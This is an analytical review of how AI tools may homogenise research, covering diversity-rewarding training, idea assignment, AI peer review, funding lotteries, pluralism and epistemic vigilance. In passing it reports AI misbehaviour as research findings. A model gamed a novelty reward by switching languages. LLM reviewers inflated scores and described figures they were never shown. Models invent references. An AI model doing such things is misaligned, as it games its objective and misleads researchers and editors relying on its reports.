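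In mathematics, a program can check the answers, so researchers can tell useful variety from noise. If extra variety leads to new approaches, a model that makes many attempts should solve more problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards on competition problems, using a small Qwen model.

| What training rewarded | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 128 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
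| Correct answers | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correct answers in unusual wording | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correct answers by different methods | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Rewarding unusual wording barely helped. The model often earned that reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Rewarding different methods helped with both single and repeated attempts.

No such check exists for most research questions, and measures based on embeddings can reflect wording rather than substance. In Deng and colleagues' data, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while the model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope scored 0.71 because both came with sensors and an app. These measures made the gap between people and the model look two to three times as large as it did when the researchers counted categories.

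### Would several models help?

If one model repeats itself, a field could use several. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested a version of this idea with small models that learned from one another's output. The researchers divided a fixed collection of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this new text, divided it equally among the copies and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts text that people wrote.

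At first, the single model did best because it had learned from all the text, but it deteriorated quickly once it began learning from its own output. Averaged over ten rounds, groups of four models did best. Groups of 16 started badly but improved. With a larger model, the best group size over ten rounds rose from four to 16. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with real text in each round narrowed the differences but did not change the pattern.

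Hodel and West suggest that a model can still learn something from another model's text, while the text it generates itself mostly repeats what it already contains. Their work is good evidence that variety among models can slow model collapse. It is weaker evidence that such variety would keep research diverse, since a group of models could predict encyclopaedia articles well and still recommend the same experiment to everyone.

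The copies also had less material in common than commercial models probably do. They shared their original training, but the texts they were given in the first round did not overlap. If four companies each trained a model on 100 million documents, with 90 million common to all four, the models would together cover 130 million documents, only 30% more than one model alone. With no overlap, they would cover 400 million. Companies can still make their models differ by tuning them differently, but Bao and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' hypotheses.

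Hodel and West measured diversity with the same effective-number formula used to count the different explanations of poor sleep. When every model has equal weight, the formula counts the models. A university that bought four chatbots would therefore score four even if the chatbots always agreed. Counting the different answers they give to its researchers' questions would be a better measure.

### Giving each researcher a different idea

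A system that can see what it has suggested to everyone can avoid repeating itself. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* presents one called DivAlign. For each researcher, it generates five research ideas and scores how well each one fits. A good fit means that the researcher could carry out the project, understands the relevant literature well enough to defend it and would learn something from it. DivAlign then assigns the ideas one at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of:

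fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already assigned

Suppose one researcher has been given a project on uncertainty in medical scans. The idea that best fits a colleague is almost the same, with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.90, so its value is 0.62. Another idea fits the colleague slightly less well, at 0.76, but has a similarity of only 0.30. Its value is higher, at 0.70, so the colleague gets that one.

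When each of the 95 AI researchers got their best-fitting idea, the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour was 0.663. DivAlign lowered this to 0.608, while average fit fell only from 0.774 to 0.773. Handing out unusual ideas at random would be a poor substitute, because in a pilot with 24 researchers, ideas scored 0.765 for fit with their intended recipients and only 0.594 with the others.

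Even with the penalty for repetition, the suggestions were more alike when they came from a more capable model. Nearest-neighbour similarity rose from 0.608 to 0.620 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the main test, Haiku both generated the ideas and rated their fit, and the 95 researchers did not rate the suggestions made for them. Sixteen other AI researchers more often preferred DivAlign's sets of ideas to sets produced from brief profiles, for quality as well as variety, but nobody carried out the projects. In the simulations of personalised advice, the AI had exact information about what would work for each team, whereas DivAlign has to estimate this from published papers.

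DivAlign also needs a central record of everyone's suggestions. An ordinary chatbot that keeps its users' conversations separate has no such record, and researchers may not want to share their unpublished plans with a system that advises their rivals. Whoever ran DivAlign would have considerable influence over a field, since the order in which ideas are assigned and the definition of a good fit affect who gets which idea.

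### Reviewers with different personalities

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) applied personas to peer review. They told one model to act as several reviewers, including a theorist who emphasises formal arguments, an empiricist who looks for rigorous experiments and a teacher who cares about clear explanation. Another AI agent then weighed their reviews and reached a decision.

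For 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, the theorist, the empiricist and the teacher each matched the conference's accept-or-reject decision 68–72% of the time. A majority vote of all the personas matched it 75.1% of the time. The agent that weighed their reviews matched it 81.8% of the time, and the average human reviewer 83.9%. Combining the reviews helped, but the main results don't include a panel of identical reviewers, so the gain may have come from having more reviews and a better way of combining them rather than from the different personas.

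Matching past decisions is also a strange target for a tool meant to add variety, because a panel that spotted a brilliant paper the conference had wrongly rejected would score lower. Personas change what a model emphasises, but they can't give it knowledge it lacks. The deciding agent also discards claims it can't verify in the manuscript or a summary of related work. This is a sensible defence against invented criticisms, but it might also remove the pharmacist's point that some patients collect their tablets and leave them in a drawer.

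### Can a model learn scientists' taste?

All of these methods need a way to recognise good ideas, and general-purpose models are bad at predicting what scientists will think of one. Bao and colleagues trained a model specifically for this, using the ratings from their survey. They took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently and trained the model to give the preferred one a higher score. In models of this kind, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a scientist would prefer the first:

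probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

If two hypotheses score 1.2 and 0.4 for novelty, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 69%.

The trained model picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated more novel in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social science pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of three leading general-purpose reward models scored 49%. Bao and colleagues compare these results with human peer reviewers, who agreed with each other on 61% of pairs of conference papers. The comparison is rough because those reviewers were judging finished papers, mostly in other fields.

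A model like this could filter thousands of AI-generated ideas, but it could also reinforce the preferences it learned. Scientists in the survey thought that hypotheses resembling their own were less novel but more likely to be true. A 0.2 increase in cosine similarity was associated with a probability rating about 0.7 points higher on a nine-point scale. If developers train an idea generator to score well with a model that has learned this preference, it will tend to produce ideas that match what scientists already believe. Rewarding novelty as well would counter this tendency, so much depends on how developers weigh novelty against probability.

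In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) have already used a judge of this general kind to train an idea generator. They first trained the judge on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The version they used to train the generator was right for 77% of pairs in the main test. They then trained another model to propose ideas that the judge ranked highly. Three other LLMs rated its ideas as having more potential impact than the untrained version's in about 80% of comparisons. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect guide, since some important papers attract few at first, and that scientific taste should also include recognising distinctive and diverse ideas.

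Such a judge could also create a feedback loop through citations. If scientists adopt the ideas it rates highly, they will write more papers on those subjects and cite one another. The next judge will be trained on those citations, which will seem to confirm the earlier judge's ratings.

Adding a reward for variety would not necessarily break this loop. In the DARLING example, the moon explanation lost because its quality score was 0.1, which no amount of difference could make up for. By 1970, most researchers had given up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, so a judge trained on citations that year might well have scored that idea just as low.

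Bao and colleagues distinguish learning a community's current taste, which their model shows is feasible, from learning how that taste changes. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained on papers up to 2024 also did well on papers from 2025, but tastes seldom change much in a year. A harder test would be to train a judge only on papers from before 1980 and see whether, among ideas that were unpopular then, it ranks those that later proved right above those that deserved to fail.

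## What would methodological pluralism require of funders, journals and researchers?

An AI tool can suggest an unpopular method, but someone still has to fund the researchers who know how to use it, publish their results and train their successors. Methodological pluralism, the idea that some subjects need several methods, gives funders and journals a reason to support such methods deliberately. Philosophers developed the view mostly from examples in biology and chemistry, without AI in mind. Funders and journals have tried a few of the measures it suggests, but there is very little evidence on whether they make research methods more varied.

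### Why one subject may need several methods

In *Why integrative pluralism?*, the philosopher Mitchell considers how insect colonies divide up their work. Age, learning and genes can all play a part, and biologists build models that isolate one cause at a time. These models don't contradict each other, because each leaves out the causes that the others describe. To explain an actual honeybee colony, a biologist has to combine them, and the combination that works for honeybees often won't work for ants, whose colonies usually have much less genetic variety. Under integrative pluralism, Mitchell therefore expects one correct explanation for honeybees and another for leaf-cutting ants, but no single theory that replaces all the models.

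Mitchell also thinks specialists are wrong to answer their own questions and ignore everyone else's. In the blood-pressure example, a pharmacologist could explain why the tablet makes people urinate often, and a sociologist could explain why lorry drivers can't keep pulling over. Unless the two talked, neither would understand why drivers in particular give up the tablet. But Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) conclude in *Pluralism and complexity without integration?* that integration suits only a certain class of complex systems, so funders shouldn't demand it of every project.

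In *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, Chang (2016) argues for keeping several "systems of practice" alive in every field. A system of practice is a set of research activities that fit together and serve particular aims. One example is the splitting of water with electricity. Oxygen appears at one electrode and hydrogen at the other, in some experiments as much as three feet away. If the current breaks up single particles of water, it is hard to explain why the two gases appear so far apart. Chemists disagreed about this for a century, while their experimental methods became fairly standard and the field flourished.

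Chang also argues that chemists were wrong to abandon phlogiston, a substance that supposedly left materials when they burned. At least 23 authors in the eighteenth century connected it with electricity, and Chang suggests that chemists who kept looking for it might have discovered the electron much sooner. This example is weaker than that of the chemists who studied electricity, because nobody can test what would have happened. Those chemists did keep several theories going, though even they might have done better with one.

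Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, is more concerned with criticism. Data support a theory only with the help of background assumptions. For example, pharmacy records are evidence about who takes a tablet only if people take what they collect. If everyone in a field makes that assumption, nobody is likely to question it. Longino argues that a community needs four things to catch such assumptions:

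- public places to criticise evidence, methods and reasoning
- beliefs that change in response to criticism
- public standards that critics can appeal to
- equality of intellectual authority, so that nobody wins an argument through power or by excluding dissenters.

These philosophers disagree about where research should end up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Longino and two co-authors, Kellert and Waters, think that some phenomena may always need incompatible accounts, while Mitchell expects the accounts of a particular process to fit together. In *The Third Way* (2002), Kitcher, whose chemists split their efforts between two methods, calls Longino's general approach fruitful but her pluralism "unclear and unmotivated". A funder doesn't need to settle this dispute, since either view gives it a reason to support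 more than one method now.

### Tolerating, combining and funding

Supporting other methods can mean just tolerating them, or it can mean also hiring people who use them. A department may let its staff do interview studies, but if it gives every new post to someone who analyses records, nobody there will know how to interview once the last interviewer retires.

Combining methods produces things that no single method could. Chang's example is satellite navigation, which relies on Newtonian physics to keep the satellites in place, quantum mechanics to run their clocks and relativity to correct those clocks. Rivals can also borrow from each other. The chemist Lavoisier based the theory that replaced phlogiston partly on experiments by people who believed in phlogiston.

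Money spent on one method could have gone elsewhere. Chang accepts a limit, asking for "as many of the best systems as we can afford to maintain". A funder therefore needs a way to decide which systems are good enough to keep and how many it can afford.

Variety is also unhelpful in some parts of research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) describes concerns that disagreement over how to classify species makes it harder to protect them. Teams studying blood pressure could use different methods but agree on what counts as stopping a medicine, so they can compare their results.

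### Does pluralism mean that anything goes?

Pluralists can reject some methods, such as astrology. Mitchell explicitly denies that they must support every method, and so does Longino, who treats observation and experiment as the most secure grounds for judging a theory. A clear conflict with observation is grounds for rejecting a theory. In practice, Longino notes, researchers often keep a central theory until its failure is overwhelming and they have an alternative.

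AI-based methods should be judged as other methods are, by their own standards and by the standards all methods share. An interviewer who talks to 40 patients and reports only the ten who fit the theory has broken the rules of interviewing. A model that predicts well for the patients it learned from but badly for new ones has failed as a predictor. Either study also fails if it contradicts something that anyone can check. But if the interviewer never tried to estimate a percentage, it would be unfair to reject the interviews because 40 people are too few to estimate one.

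Longino says that equality of authority doesn't require giving everyone equal authority on every matter, regardless of their training or record. On her account, a group can also lose its standing if it fails to respond to criticism.

This answers the crude charge of relativism, but pluralism is harder to distinguish from relativism than pluralists sometimes suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that serious relativists accept context-dependent standards too. It also describes climate scepticism as a hard case, because some dissent damages research instead of improving it.

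### Ten grants on one disease

Suppose a funder has ten grants for research on high blood pressure, and 40 proposals that its panel considers good enough to fund. Of these, 24 would use AI to analyse existing records, eight would run trials and eight would interview patients at home. If the funder funds the ten highest-scoring proposals, it gets nine records projects and one trial. Under a pluralist rule, it sets aside three grants for trials and two for interviews, and gives the other five to the best records projects.

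Suppose also that a records project has a 30% chance of producing a useful finding, a trial 25% and an interview study 20%. All the records projects might share a flaw, such as counting tablets in a drawer as tablets taken, and in that case none of their findings would be useful. (All these numbers are invented, and apart from the shared flaw, each project succeeds or fails independently.)

| Outcome | Highest scores | Pluralist rule |
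| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful findings expected, if the records are sound | 2.95 | 2.65 |
| Useful findings expected, if the records are flawed | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Chance of no useful finding, if the records are sound | 3% | 5% |
| Chance of no useful finding, if the records are flawed | 75% | 27% |

If the records are sound, the rule reduces the funder's useful findings by about a tenth and makes complete failure slightly more likely. If they are flawed, the funder does far better with the rule. To get more useful findings on average, the funder should adopt the rule if the likelihood of a shared flaw is above 25%. To reduce the risk of ending up with nothing, it should adopt the rule if that likelihood is above about 3%.

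The interviews could also reveal the flaw, a benefit the table leaves out. A funder that paid for nine records projects and one trial might publish several misleading findings and count them as successes.

The usual measures of success might also make the rule look worse than it is. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examined education research funded by the US National Science Foundation. Funded scholars with more diverse topics had slightly larger gains in productivity but weaker results on citation-based measures. The study looked at diversity of topics, not methods, but a funder that judged a varied portfolio by citations alone could easily conclude that the portfolio had failed.

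### Drawing lots

A funder can also get a mixture of methods without reserving places for any one method. In a partial lottery, experts decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder then draws the winners at random. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have used this approach. If the blood-pressure funder drew ten of its 40 proposals, it would on average fund six records projects, two trials and two interview studies.

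The lottery can't help proposals that the panel rejects before the draw. If the panel had wrongly rejected half of the interview proposals, only four would be among the 36 proposals in the draw, and the average number of interview proposals funded would fall from two to about 1.1.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has been trialling a partial lottery for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000 each, since 2022. In one round, it made 212 awards from 1,200 applications (British Academy, 2025). The Academy extended the trial to 2028 after its first three years (*Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025). By then, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage accounted for a larger share of both applications and awards, as did researchers of Black or Black British background. Some universities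 that the Academy had rarely or never supported also won grants.

This is encouraging, but the applicants changed as well as the winners, so the draw may not explain all of the difference. The results also concern people and universities, so they don't show whether the funded projects used more varied methods. The trial wasn't designed to test the effects of AI.

A lottery might reduce the incentive to write for an AI judge, because polishing a proposal that is already good enough would no longer improve its chances. It might also encourage people to use AI to write more proposals, since each acceptable one would have another chance of funding. Limiting applications per person would help prevent this.

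Another drawback of simple lotteries, which *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* criticises, is that a proposal can lose to one that is clearly worse. The blood-pressure funder could avoid the worst cases by funding any outstanding proposals first and drawing lots only among those that its panel can't rank against each other.

### Paying for data that nobody has

Reserved grants and lotteries don't help a subject that nobody proposes to study because it has no data. Hao and colleagues, who found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than others, want AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data from places they couldn't previously reach. The University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, says the findings point to a need for policies that reward work in areas with little data.

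In blood pressure research, a funder could pay researchers to visit patients and count their remaining tablets. AI teams could then analyse those counts too, so the money would support more than one method. But if the funder stopped there, researchers might concentrate on the new dataset as they had on the old one. The funder would need to keep paying for new data, and to accept that a team could spend three years collecting it and publish very little. No one seems to have tested whether such funding counters the narrowing caused by AI.

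### What journals could do

The simplest change an editor can make is to choose reviewers with different expertise, like the statistician and the pharmacist who found different problems in the pharmacy paper. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect and comes from studies of how often reviewers make the same points.

Journals can also make more room for null results by offering registered reports. Researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data, and reviewers assess the plan. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the result whatever it is, provided the researchers do what they proposed. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may be because researchers choose the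 format for ideas they doubt, and many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier work. Even so, 96% is far too high to reflect how often psychologists' tests support their hypotheses.

That comparison predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether registered reports would counter the shortage of null findings that Bao and colleagues link to AI. Registered reports would stop journals from rejecting a study because it found no effect, but they would not make a chatbot more likely to suggest a null hypothesis. They also suit some methods better than others, since interviewers, for example, often change their questions after hearing the first few answers, which is hard to plan in advance. A journal that required registered reports for everything would publish more null results but probably fewer interview studies.

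Publishing in several languages would help researchers whose subjects or readers are local, but only if other people can find their work. *Generative AI for Academic Publishing?* (Ma, 2024) discusses Scopus AI, a search tool that summarises research from the journals in one large index. Most of those journals are in English and come from North America and Western Europe. Ma argues, without testing it, that researchers cite the papers the tool recommends from this index, which makes it more important to publish in the indexed journals.

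A Brazilian journal could therefore publish an excellent study in Portuguese that nobody relying on such a tool would find. The journal could add an English summary, and the companies that run indexes could include more journals in other languages. AI translation makes both cheaper. But if journals published everything in English, they would lose the readers who most need the Portuguese.

### What researchers could do

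Researchers can decide what they want to know before they ask a model. Each member of a team could write down a question, two or three possible explanations and what would count against each before opening the chatbot. The team would start with its own range of ideas and could later see which ones the model had displaced. Its members would also be less likely to mistake the question that the model answers most fluently for the one that matters. There is little direct evidence that this order keeps a field's ideas more varied, but an inexpensive trial could test it by randomly assigning teams to consult the model first or last.

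They can also use a second method alongside an AI-based one, even on a small scale. In the invented tablet study, a fifth of the people who kept collecting their tablets never took them. If the team with the pharmacy records had visited 20 randomly chosen people who kept collecting tablets, it would have had a 99% chance of meeting at least one who didn't take them (1 − 0.8²⁰). Twenty visits would be enough to reveal the problem, though too few to measure it.

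The second method has to be able to fail in a different way from the first. Running two AI models on the same records would not have found anyone's drawer, because the drawers aren't in the records.

### Rewarding what output counts miss

A university that counts papers will notice the time that visits take but not their benefits. Hosseini, Earp and Mann argue that AI makes such counts even less reliable because it speeds up writing and computing but leaves work such as mentoring and community engagement largely as slow as before. They want assessment to recognise two kinds of human contribution, namely judgement that somebody answers for, such as deciding which evidence to trust and defending that decision, and sustained work with people, including teaching and building trust with a community.

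They suggest more detailed statements of who did what on a paper, credit for a wider range of outputs, CVs that describe a researcher's work in prose, and testimony from people who know the work. They also admit that applicants could use AI to embellish these descriptions, and that the measures won't be enough on their own. Somebody has to spend time finding out what a researcher actually did, and universities adopted paper counts because they were short of that time.

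Rewarding human contributions wouldn't automatically make research more varied, since an excellent mentor might teach thirty students the same method. But it would give sociologists a reason to keep visiting tenants even when they could publish more by studying housing adverts.

### Who decides which approaches deserve protection?

The hardest problem for pluralists is deciding which approaches to protect, because protecting some means refusing others. Longino writes that dissenting voices "must be cultivated". Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, asks whether this would oblige a scientific community to cultivate racist scientists, which would be an absurd result for a theory that people often use to defend the inclusion of minorities.

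Longino's defenders usually reply that racist scientists forfeit their place by ignoring criticism. Hicks finds this inadequate because those scientists would say they had answered their critics, and the argument would turn into a technical dispute about what counts as an answer. More importantly, Hicks thinks the main objection to racist science is moral and would remain even if its supporters answered every critic. Hicks would therefore exclude it openly for attacking people's equality. This is more honest about the reason, but it gives whoever decides a power that others could misuse. Hicks draws on John Stuart Mill to reject the objection that such exclusion threatens freedom of inquiry.

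Most funding decisions are less dramatic, and the danger is that people protect the methods they use themselves. A panel of experts on records, for example, will tend to favour research that uses records. Asking an AI model which methods deserve support wouldn't solve this, since it would probably name the ones that are already common. Kitcher has proposed that the public should help set research priorities, after learning about the relevant science and hearing what other people need. Patients on the blood-pressure panel might have mentioned the drawers. But they couldn't easily judge whether a trial had enough participants, so they would need to share the decision with people who could.

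A funder could make its choices easier to challenge by asking the supporters of a protected method to state in advance what they expect to learn that other methods can't show. It could review the method after, say, five years, with some reviewers who use it and some who don't. If the interviewers had learned nothing that was missing from the records, and had ignored people who pointed this out, the funder could give their two grants to another method. The reviewers would have to judge what the interviewers had learned, because comparing how many papers each group had published would again favour research based on records.

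## Can epistemic vigilance work when AI produces and judges research?

Epistemic vigilance means checking sources and content before accepting what one is told. Researchers practise it when they decide whether to believe a colleague, a paper or a chatbot, and a funder practises it when it reviews a protected method every five years. Vigilance can catch many false answers, although AI removes some of the clues people rely on. It is much worse at catching homogenisation, because a hundred teams can each check the same sound answer without learning that the others got it too.

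### What people check

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. They compare communication to walking through a crowd. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also watch where others are going and pay more attention when someone looks aggressive. Listeners can likewise trust a speaker while staying vigilant.

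Some checks concern whether the source is reliable, meaning competent enough to have true information and honest enough to share it. Competence and honesty both depend on the topic and the situation, so an art dealer may be trustworthy about Japanese prints in general but less so about one they are selling.

People also check the content of what they are told. If a colleague tells a doctor that patients never stop taking a certain tablet, and the doctor has met some who did, the doctor has to trust either the colleague or those memories less. Sperber and colleagues think people compare a claim only with the few beliefs that come to mind as they work out what it means, because checking it against everything they know would take too long.

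### Why these checks work less well with AI

A detailed, well-written review used to be a fair sign of competence, because its author had to know the subject and spend hours on the paper. LLMs can now write such a review without that knowledge or effort. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), LLM reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given.

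*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* compared AI and human reviews of 50 ICLR papers. On average, GPT-5 rated the quality of reviews by another model, Qwen3, at 5.8 out of 7 and human reviews at 3.5. Yet Qwen3's scores barely distinguished accepted papers, which averaged 7.95, from rejected ones, which averaged 7.86. The gap between accepted and rejected papers was 0.87 points in GPT-5's scores and 1.53 in the human reviewers', though the human scores had helped decide which papers were accepted.

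Vigilance keeps people honest partly because they have reputations to lose. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that people tell the truth largely because their listeners are on guard. Scientists who mislead colleagues can lose trust and then their careers, while a model has nothing comparable to lose. The company that sells the model has a reputation to protect, but one researcher who catches a mistake has little effect on sales, and the next researcher may get the same wrong answer.

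A track record can partly replace reputation. Sperber and colleagues point out that people who know little about how Google ranks pages still rely on it because they have seen it work. But *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that when a model is highly accurate, people may be more likely to accept its remaining errors. If a tool gets one in 200 answers wrong, someone who checks 100 of them has a 61% chance of finding no mistakes (0.995¹⁰⁰), and might reasonably stop checking.

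Researchers who check a model's answer against what they already know can't catch an error they share with the model. If everyone in a field assumes that patients take the tablets they collect, a model trained on that field's papers will give answers that fit the assumption. The check could also make research more alike. A researcher who asks for ten explanations and throws out the implausible ones will remove some mistakes, but might also discard a correct theory that seems implausible at first, as the theory that bacteria cause ulcers did.

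People also check one source against another. Sperber and colleagues note that a widely shared belief deserves extra confidence only if people reached it independently. If two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent, about 1.2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If the second model instead repeats 60% of the first one's errors, about 6.5% of those answers will be wrong. The models will also agree more often, on 92% of questions rather than 82%, so they will look more trustworthy.

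### Do experts notice when AI is wrong?

Most of the experiments involve doctors, because researchers can mark their answers right or wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

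The table covers the 48 cases in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong.

| Did any source seem to support the AI's wrong answer? | Cases | Physician kept the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| Yes | 23 | 8 (35%) |

These physicians checked, as a vigilant person should, and the check misled them. But there were only 48 cases, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers would seem well supported. Questions with misleading sources may be harder, and physicians who already have doubts may more readily see support for another answer.

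*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* advises reviewers to form their own view of a paper before they look at any AI feedback. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment formed their own view first, and still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers after seeing the AI's. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so forming a view beforehand may have helped, but not enough to prevent these reversals.

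Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of cases correctly, down from 79.7%. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

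Explanations have not reliably helped people catch errors in AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even with visual explanations. In another, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some of the explanations contained errors. Labelling advice as AI-generated may not help much either. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice but researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. The experiment did not test an explicit warning that the advice might be wrong.

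A checklist looks more promising. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) sorted the mistakes in AI answers to scientific questions into 20 patterns. When ten more scientists tried the list, it helped them notice problems they had overlooked. But ten is a small sample, and if a whole field used the same list, everyone might overlook the mistakes it leaves out.

AI can also help people find errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers, and experts confirmed 83.2% of the 316 possible mistakes they checked. About one in six was a false alarm, and the confirmation rate doesn't measure how many mistakes GPT-5 missed. But human reviewers also miss many errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues, who ran the ICML trial, cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw.

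### Why careful people can miss a narrowing field

Checking each answer more carefully would still not reveal that the answers were too alike. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts assessed research on microbes that cause cancer. The models rated the strength of the evidence much as the experts did, but they tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the experts named different, complementary ones. An editor who compared one model's report with one expert's could easily conclude that either was good enough.

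Suppose that without AI, 30 of 100 teams would blame phones for teenagers' poor sleep, and that 60% of a model's answers give this explanation. A team that asks once and gets this answer has no reason to be suspicious. If all 100 teams asked once and compared their answers, they would count about 60 phone answers, far more than the 20 to 40 they would expect by chance without the model. One researcher could discover the repetition by asking the model 100 times, but would still need to know what people suggest without AI and how many other teams had acted on the answer.

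Anyone can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist, but a single reader can't see patterns in invented references across papers. Using a large collection of papers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that invented references are spread widely and disproportionately credit men and already prominent scholars.

Sperber and colleagues call individual vigilance "short-sighted" at this scale. People may notice when two witnesses in the same room have copied each other, but not when thousands of strangers have. The illusion of exploratory breadth makes the problem even harder to notice. Sperber and colleagues look to institutions for better checks, such as workshops, peer review and PhD examinations.

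### What institutions could check

Institutions could start by asking for more useful disclosures. "We used AI" could mean that a model corrected the punctuation or that it chose the research question. A journal could ask which model and version the authors used, at what stage, and whether the research question came from it. If forty papers on phones and sleep all named the same model as the source of their question, an editor would have reason to investigate.

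A log of prompts would reveal more, such as whether a team had asked for one idea or twenty. But it would also contain unpublished plans, and authors could leave out anything embarrassing. Journals could better protect the plans by keeping the logs private and publishing only totals.

Journals could also measure the variety of their submissions and accepted papers each year. If interview studies make up 20% of submissions but 11% of accepted papers, the editor should examine the judging. If interview studies have instead fallen to 11% of submissions, the cause lies earlier, perhaps in the authors' tools or in what authors think the judges want. Journals could count the criticisms shared by reviewers of the same paper to see whether reviews are becoming repetitive. People should also read a random sample each year, because a change of style can look like a change of subject when variety is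 measured with embeddings.

A tool needs a separate test for each job it does. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve AI reviewers, including their own, Skepthical. The table shows the share of errors that four of the reviewers found in the astrophysics papers when given detailed instructions.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General problems |
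| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% |

Skepthical did best on citations, probably because it has to retrieve and read the cited papers. It had no such lead on machine-learning papers, where the other models' knowledge of the literature seemed better. Two AI reviewers trained on past reviews or on errors in papers found less than 3% of the planted errors in either field. A journal could reasonably use these results to choose a tool for checking numbers.

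They would be a poor reason to let the tool choose papers, because Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether it can judge novelty or significance. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes asking six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models, all now old, accepted nearly every paper.

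### Critically Engaged Pragmatism

In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the philosopher Lee (2026) proposes a scientific norm under which communities that use AI to evaluate research should keep asking what each tool is for and whether it is reliable for that purpose.

Lee worries about "inference by false ascent", in which people give a narrow measure a grander name, then use it for everything the name seems to cover. The journal impact factor began as a way for librarians to decide which journals to buy. People came to call it a measure of "scientific impact", then used it to judge individual papers and scientists.

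Lee's main example is a set of programs, published in 2020, that predict whether a study will replicate, meaning that other researchers who repeat it will get the same result. The programs were right 65% to 78% of the time. A health agency might want to use one to decide which blood pressure findings to trust.

The agency would first ask what the program had learned to predict. Its developers trained it on 96 psychology studies that other teams had repeated, and counted a replication as successful if the team that ran it called it a success. The teams nearly always did so when they got a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

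The next question is whether the agency needs to know that. Suppose a study finds that text reminders keep an extra 6% of patients on their tablets, with a standard error of 2 points. A result is usually significant if it is more than about two standard errors from zero, and this one is three. A smaller study also finds 6%, but with a standard error of 4, so its result is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and the replication "fails". Yet weighting each study by its precision and combining them gives:

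standard error = 1 / √(1/2² + 1/4²) ≈ 1.8

The combined estimate is still 6%, now about 3.4 standard errors from zero. The failed replication has made the finding more believable.

The choice of measure greatly changes the program's training data. The replication teams judged 39% of the studies successful, but 68% had a significant effect when the old and new data were combined. A program that predicted the teams' verdicts perfectly would therefore be wrong about at least roughly 29% of the studies if the agency wanted to know whether the combined data showed an effect.

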